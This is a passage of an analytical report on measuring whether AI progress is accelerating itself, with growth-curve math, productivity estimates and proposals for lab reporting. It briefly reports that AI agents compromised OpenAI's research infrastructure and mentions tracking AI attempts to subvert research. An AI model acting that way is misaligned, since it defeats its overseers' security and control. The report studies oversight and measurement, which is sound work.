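If he is right, there may still be a feedback loop, but part of it depends on the company's spending. Better AI leads Anthropic to buy more chips, which speed up research. That part stops when the money or the supply of chips runs out. It also does not count toward self-sustaining acceleration, which by definition must continue with outside inputs held fixed.

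### The choice of scale

Whether a growth curve bends depends on the units. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives chess players' Elo ratings as one example. Ratings of chess programs have risen roughly in a straight line. But Elo measures strength on a logarithmic scale, and a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten. The programs' odds against a given opponent have therefore grown roughly exponentially.

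Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability works like a thermometer, on which one more degree always means the same amount of extra heat. Without such a scale, he thinks, claims that AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall describe the measure as much as the AI. Jafari and colleagues maintain that rescaling the individual test losses does not change their estimate of p, provided the order stays the same. This is hard to accept, because an index that rises by 15 points every year has a constant pace, and so a p of 0, while its exponential has a p of 1.

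If A goes to infinity at some date, ln A does too, so plots of the inverse growth rate for the two measures reach zero on the same date. But if one plot is straight, the other is curved, and a forecaster who fits a straight line to the curved one will get the wrong date.

Other changes of scale can produce a singularity that the original measure doesn't have. Suppose an AI system makes 10 mistakes per 100 hours of work, and its developers reduce that number by two each year.

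| Year | Mistakes per 100 hours | Average hours between mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 16.7 |
| 3 | 4 | 25 |
| 4 | 2 | 50 |
| 5 | 0 | infinite |

The last column is an exact hyperbola with p equal to 2. Its inverse growth rate falls in a straight line from five years to zero, and extrapolating that line gives the correct date for the singularity. On that date, the system simply stops making mistakes at this kind of work. The number of mistakes removed per year never increased.

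Time horizons behave somewhat like the last column. If a task consists of many steps and any error ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9 percent, it has the same chance of completing 693. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that METR's horizon would go to infinity if a model became perfectly reliable at tasks like those in the suite, however long they were. Such a model might still be poor at learning from few examples or at having original ideas. An infinite horizon also need not shorten research cycles, because the horizon measures how long a task a model can handle, not how fast it works.

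The equations for self-improving AI are mostly about the efficiency of algorithms, and there is much less public data on that. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match the language model GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Efficiency therefore doubled about every nine months on average, but two endpoints are not enough to tell whether the doubling time shortened along the way.

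## Measuring the feedback directly

Extra chips and staff can steepen a growth curve without any help from AI, so Burtsev would measure the feedback itself by estimating, over several successive development cycles, how strongly better AI speeds up research and how fast research is getting harder. Cunningham and colleagues call tracking such estimates over time arguably the most important empirical work on whether AI progress could sustain its own acceleration.

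Measuring the feedback directly also gives a result that doesn't depend on the capability index's scale. If Epoch doubled every score on its index, each point would correspond to half as much extra research, but a given improvement in algorithms would add twice as many points. The two changes cancel because the feedback starts and ends with the efficiency of algorithms, and the index is only an intermediate step.

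### What laboratories and outsiders could measure

The hardest quantity to estimate is how much more research gets done when AI becomes a little more capable. Cunningham and colleagues would like to see this measured in a randomized trial. For example, a company could give some of its researchers a new model while others keep using the previous one. Only the companies have both the research teams and the unreleased models that such a trial needs.

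An easier way to estimate the feedback is from spending. This method assumes that the useful work of AI researchers is proportional to the computing power that runs them, multiplied by their capability raised to a power γ. If the company spends its money efficiently, the response of research to capability is γ times the share of its research budget spent on running AI researchers. Older estimates imply a γ of about 0.15 to 0.3 when capability is the exponential of the Epoch index. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on the budget share.

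AI can also make discoveries that never reach the next model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was for the stronger model to perform as well as it does when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap to that level in about a week. A group of Claude agents then closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. But the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, so Claude's successor may have gained little from it.

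To measure the share of improvements that get through, a laboratory could label each change that AI proposes and record whether it passes testing, enters a training run and improves the finished model. Outsiders could not do this, and the nearest public figure is that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026. But much of a company's code has no effect on how good its next model is. Burtsev adds that the share may fall as AI produces more, because reviewers and experiments cannot keep up. Anthropic reports an early case of this, in which human review became a bottleneck as engineers merged more code.

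A laboratory could measure its generation time from its own records of when it found an improvement, when a model containing that improvement finished training, and when researchers started working with that model. Outsiders mostly see release dates, which can come well after the company's researchers start using a model. The generation time can also change for reasons unrelated to the speed of research. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it tightened security.

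Rising research difficulty is the easiest of these quantities to estimate from outside the company. If efficiency keeps growing steadily, the return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Research effort is an average of staff, computing for experiments and computing to run AI researchers, weighted by the company's spending on each. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of efficiency growth that range from 1.5-fold a year for small-scale pretraining to tenfold a year for all techniques together. To narrow this range, they need the training compute of models released since 2024, which companies rarely disclose. They also need the spending shares and the number of researchers, since published headcounts include other staff.

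### A rough calibration

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues combined the available numbers. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1.

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1 because efficiency and research effort had both been growing about threefold a year. The last term, about 6.5, comes from comparing models' index scores with their training compute. Each doubling of compute adds about 4.5 points, and they assume that a doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds as much.

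That leaves the middle term, the elasticity of research effort to capability, which must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 percent per index point. With a return of 1, research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles, or progress slows. Doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points, so a 4.5-point gain has to double research effort by itself, which requires growth of ln(2)/4.5, or about 0.15, per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15 percent more productive.

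The figure for the actual response comes from Anthropic's staff, who estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineering. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, the response is ln(4)/16, or about 9 percent per point. The whole product is then 0.56, which means each doubling of efficiency raises research effort by 48 percent. Keeping progress from slowing would take a 100 percent increase, so extra people and chips have to supply the rest.

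Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high. The figure also measures how much faster people do their own tasks, and staff are only one input to research. In Tadepalli's model of Anthropic's acceleration, for example, a fourfold rise in effective labor raises the pace of research only 2.1-fold. The response is then about 5 percent per point.

The table varies the growth rates used to calculate the return to research, but other assumptions could move the threshold. The efficiency figures are published estimates, while the tenfold growth in effort is an illustration.

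| Efficiency growth per year | Research effort growth per year | Return to research | Response needed per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 3-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 2.1 | 7% |
| 3-fold | 10-fold | 0.48 | 32% |

If efficiency is really growing tenfold a year, a response of 9 percent is already enough. The last row matters because Cunningham and colleagues left AI researchers out of their figure for research effort, as they lacked data on spending. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is growing faster than their figure but efficiency is not, the return is lower. With a response of 9 percent, the product could be anywhere from 0.27 to 1.2 across these rows.

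The spending route gives another rough check. With γ at 0.3, the response reaches 15 percent only when a company spends about half of its research budget on running AI researchers. With γ at 0.15, the response stays just under 15 percent even if the company spends its entire research budget this way.

### Why the response may be rising

An average over 16 points can hide a change along the way. If the first ten points made research 1.5 times as productive, the last six must have raised productivity another 2.7-fold to reach fourfold overall. That is a response of 16 percent per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is probably increasing, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Their conclusion that AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration therefore applies to the period as a whole,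 and they do not rule out that it will cross the threshold in the near future.

The growth in spending on AI researchers supports this, because the response in the spending formula is proportional to their share of the budget. By OpenAI's count, its median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August 2026. By November that had risen to $2,400, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). At $2,400 a day, a year of 250 working days comes to $600,000, as much as a large salary. List prices overstate what the computing costs OpenAI, but that does not explain a fourfold rise in a few months. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users' bills reached as much as $23,000 a day.

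### What the reported speed-ups show

Anthropic's fourfold figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams. They compared their output using Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without AI, on the projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought hard about the question and developers in METR's research have overestimated how much AI helps them. The calibration also pairs this answer about Mythos Preview with the index score of a different model, Opus 4.8.

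METR's survey of technical workers, published in May 2026, found smaller self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. An earlier METR study measured experienced open-source developers at work in early 2025 and found that AI made them less productive.

Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Even if engineers wrote good code eight times as fast, the rest of their work would limit the gain. If coding used to take half of their time, an eightfold speed-up in coding alone would make them only 1.8 times as productive.

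The table applies the same calculation to each figure, as if the whole gain had come from 16 index points. The comparison is only rough because the people surveyed used different models.

| Figure | Gain | Response per index point |
|---|---|---|
| METR survey, low end | 1.4 times | 2% |
| METR survey, high end | 2 times | 4% |
| Anthropic poll | 4 times | 9% |
| Code per engineer at Anthropic | 8 times | 13% |
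| Gain needed to reach the threshold | about 12 times | 15% |

None of the reported gains reaches the threshold with a return to research of 1.

Writing code faster does little for research if people still have to make all the important choices, so Anthropic also tested judgment. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked various models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged the answers. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64 percent of the time in April 2026. But at 127 other moments, when the human had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time. The improvement from 51 to 64 percent is more informative than either figure alone, and it suggests that AI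 is getting better at a part of research that could otherwise limit the feedback.

OpenAI's November data are the most direct recent evidence about real research tasks. In October, its agents completed without help an estimated 46 percent of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. If a researcher's work consisted entirely of such tasks, and checking the results took no time, the March rate would make the researcher 1.3 times as productive and the October rate 1.85 times, a 43 percent increase in productivity between the two months.

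Converting that into a response requires knowing how much more capable the models became. Claude gained its 16 points in at most 19 months, which is a pace of about six points in seven months. If OpenAI's models improved as fast, the response would be about 6 percent per point. This figure is crude, partly because it leaves out tasks that agents finish with some human help. OpenAI reported in September that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

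The success rate also depends on which tasks researchers give to agents. It understates progress if researchers assign harder tasks as the agents improve, and overstates it if they learn which tasks suit agents and delegate only those.

Success also varied by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but 25 percent of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Suppose a researcher used to divide the day equally between the two, and each success saves all the time the task would have taken. Writing serving code then takes up 78 percent of the remaining work. Raising success at monitoring to 100 percent would speed the researcher up by only another 28 percent, while raising success at writing serving code to 79 percent would more than double the pace. A laboratory that tracks only its average success rate could therefore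 badly misjudge how much the next improvement will help.

Other measures from OpenAI are even harder to interpret. By mid-August, its research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, but an hour of agent work may produce much more or much less than an hour of human work. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record, but the company's computing power had grown a lot too. High-level planning remained a minimal share of what agents wrote. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures.

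The Epoch index may be a poor stand-in for research ability. Naam compared the task lengths that models' index scores imply at 80 percent success with the task lengths in the companies' own data. The implied lengths were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The gap at OpenAI widened between June and October, so the points gained in those months reflect a smaller improvement in real research work than the benchmarks suggest.

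### What a measurement today can settle

Even a perfect measurement would describe only the present. Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that nobody can use returns over a finite range to confirm or rule out divergence unless they already know the form of the growth equation. Whether A reaches infinity depends on its behavior at every level it will reach, and stronger growth at one level can make up for weak growth at another.

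Suppose two processes start at A = 1, initially growing by 5 percent a month. The first has a growth exponent p of 1.3 until A reaches 1,000, and 0.9 from then on. The second has a p of 0.9 until A reaches 1,000, and 1.5 from then on. Measurements taken before A reached 1,000 would show the percentage growth rate rising in the first process and falling in the second. Yet the second reaches infinity in month 279, and the first never does.

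Ord still counts a total elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as some evidence against. He would also look at how the elasticity has been changing, and at how fast and how far generation times can fall. He warns that outcomes near the boundary are extremely sensitive to small differences, and that measurements of intelligence are much too noisy to tell the cases apart there. The calibration has this problem because plausible inputs can put its product on either side of 1.

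Cunningham and colleagues think even a local acceleration would be notable. In the example above, the first process never diverges, but it grows a thousandfold in 58 months, while steady exponential growth takes 138 months and the second process takes 199. Cunningham and colleagues expect that such a burst could outpace laws and institutions and turn a small technical lead into a large gap in power between companies or countries. A government worried about the next five years would care much more about the first process, which accelerates now, than about the second, which eventually diverges.

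### Proposals for reporting

Companies hold most of the data, so several authors want them to report more of it. Ord suggests that requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times may be good policy. He would prioritize pretraining and the later training stage in which models practice on problems with checkable answers.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes the most detailed list, with 14 measures. The table matches some of them to the quantities that determine the feedback.

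| Quantity | Closest measures proposed |
|---|---|
| Research productivity per unit of capability | Staff surveys; trials that compare people, AI, and people working with AI |
| Share of AI's improvements that reach the next model | Share of AI-produced code and analyses with defects |
| Generation time | None |
| Rising research difficulty | Yearly gains in compute efficiency, set against headcount and compute spending |

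Two of the other measures would together supply the budget share that Cunningham and colleagues could not find. One is how a company divides its computing power among research activities, and the other is how much of its research spending goes on computing. For example, if computing is 70 percent of the budget and 30 percent of that computing runs AI researchers, they take 21 percent of the budget. With γ at 0.3, the response would be about 6 percent per index point. The trials would be more useful for estimating the feedback if companies repeated them with successive models, since a single trial shows only how much AI helps now.

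Much of the list instead concerns whether people can still oversee the research. Chan and colleagues would track how often AI systems try to subvert the research process, how much AI contributes to high-stakes decisions, and which actions AI may take without human approval. They recommend reading the measures together. If AI took part in more major decisions while the defects in its work increased, that would be a serious concern, though either change alone might not be.

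They recognize that companies will consider some of this information sensitive. They suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly publishing only industry-wide totals, and that independent groups estimate headcounts and computing power use from public sources. Voluntary disclosure lets companies choose what to reveal. They note that companies will gladly publish strong test results but may not report weak ones.

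The two companies that have published the most data say they want better measurement. OpenAI argues that the law should require it and its competitors to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement, and says it will keep publishing regardless, within the limits of security and trade secrets. The Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's research arm on AI's effects, lists early warning signals from data on AI research among its open questions, TechRadar reports.

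Someone also has to decide what reading should trigger action. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that this is hard with the measures of Chan and colleagues, and that those measures lag behind the automation they are meant to track. A product of 1 in the calibration would be a natural threshold, but by the time an average over the past two years reached 1, the current value could be well above it.

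The same paper mentions a proposal by Lifland and colleagues to make laboratories wait before using a new model for AI research. This proposal depends less on detecting a threshold, and it would set a minimum generation time for that part of the feedback, much as delayed neutrons do in a reactor. To enforce the wait, a regulator would need to know when each laboratory's researchers start using a new model. That is also one of the dates needed to calculate the generation times that Ord wants reported.
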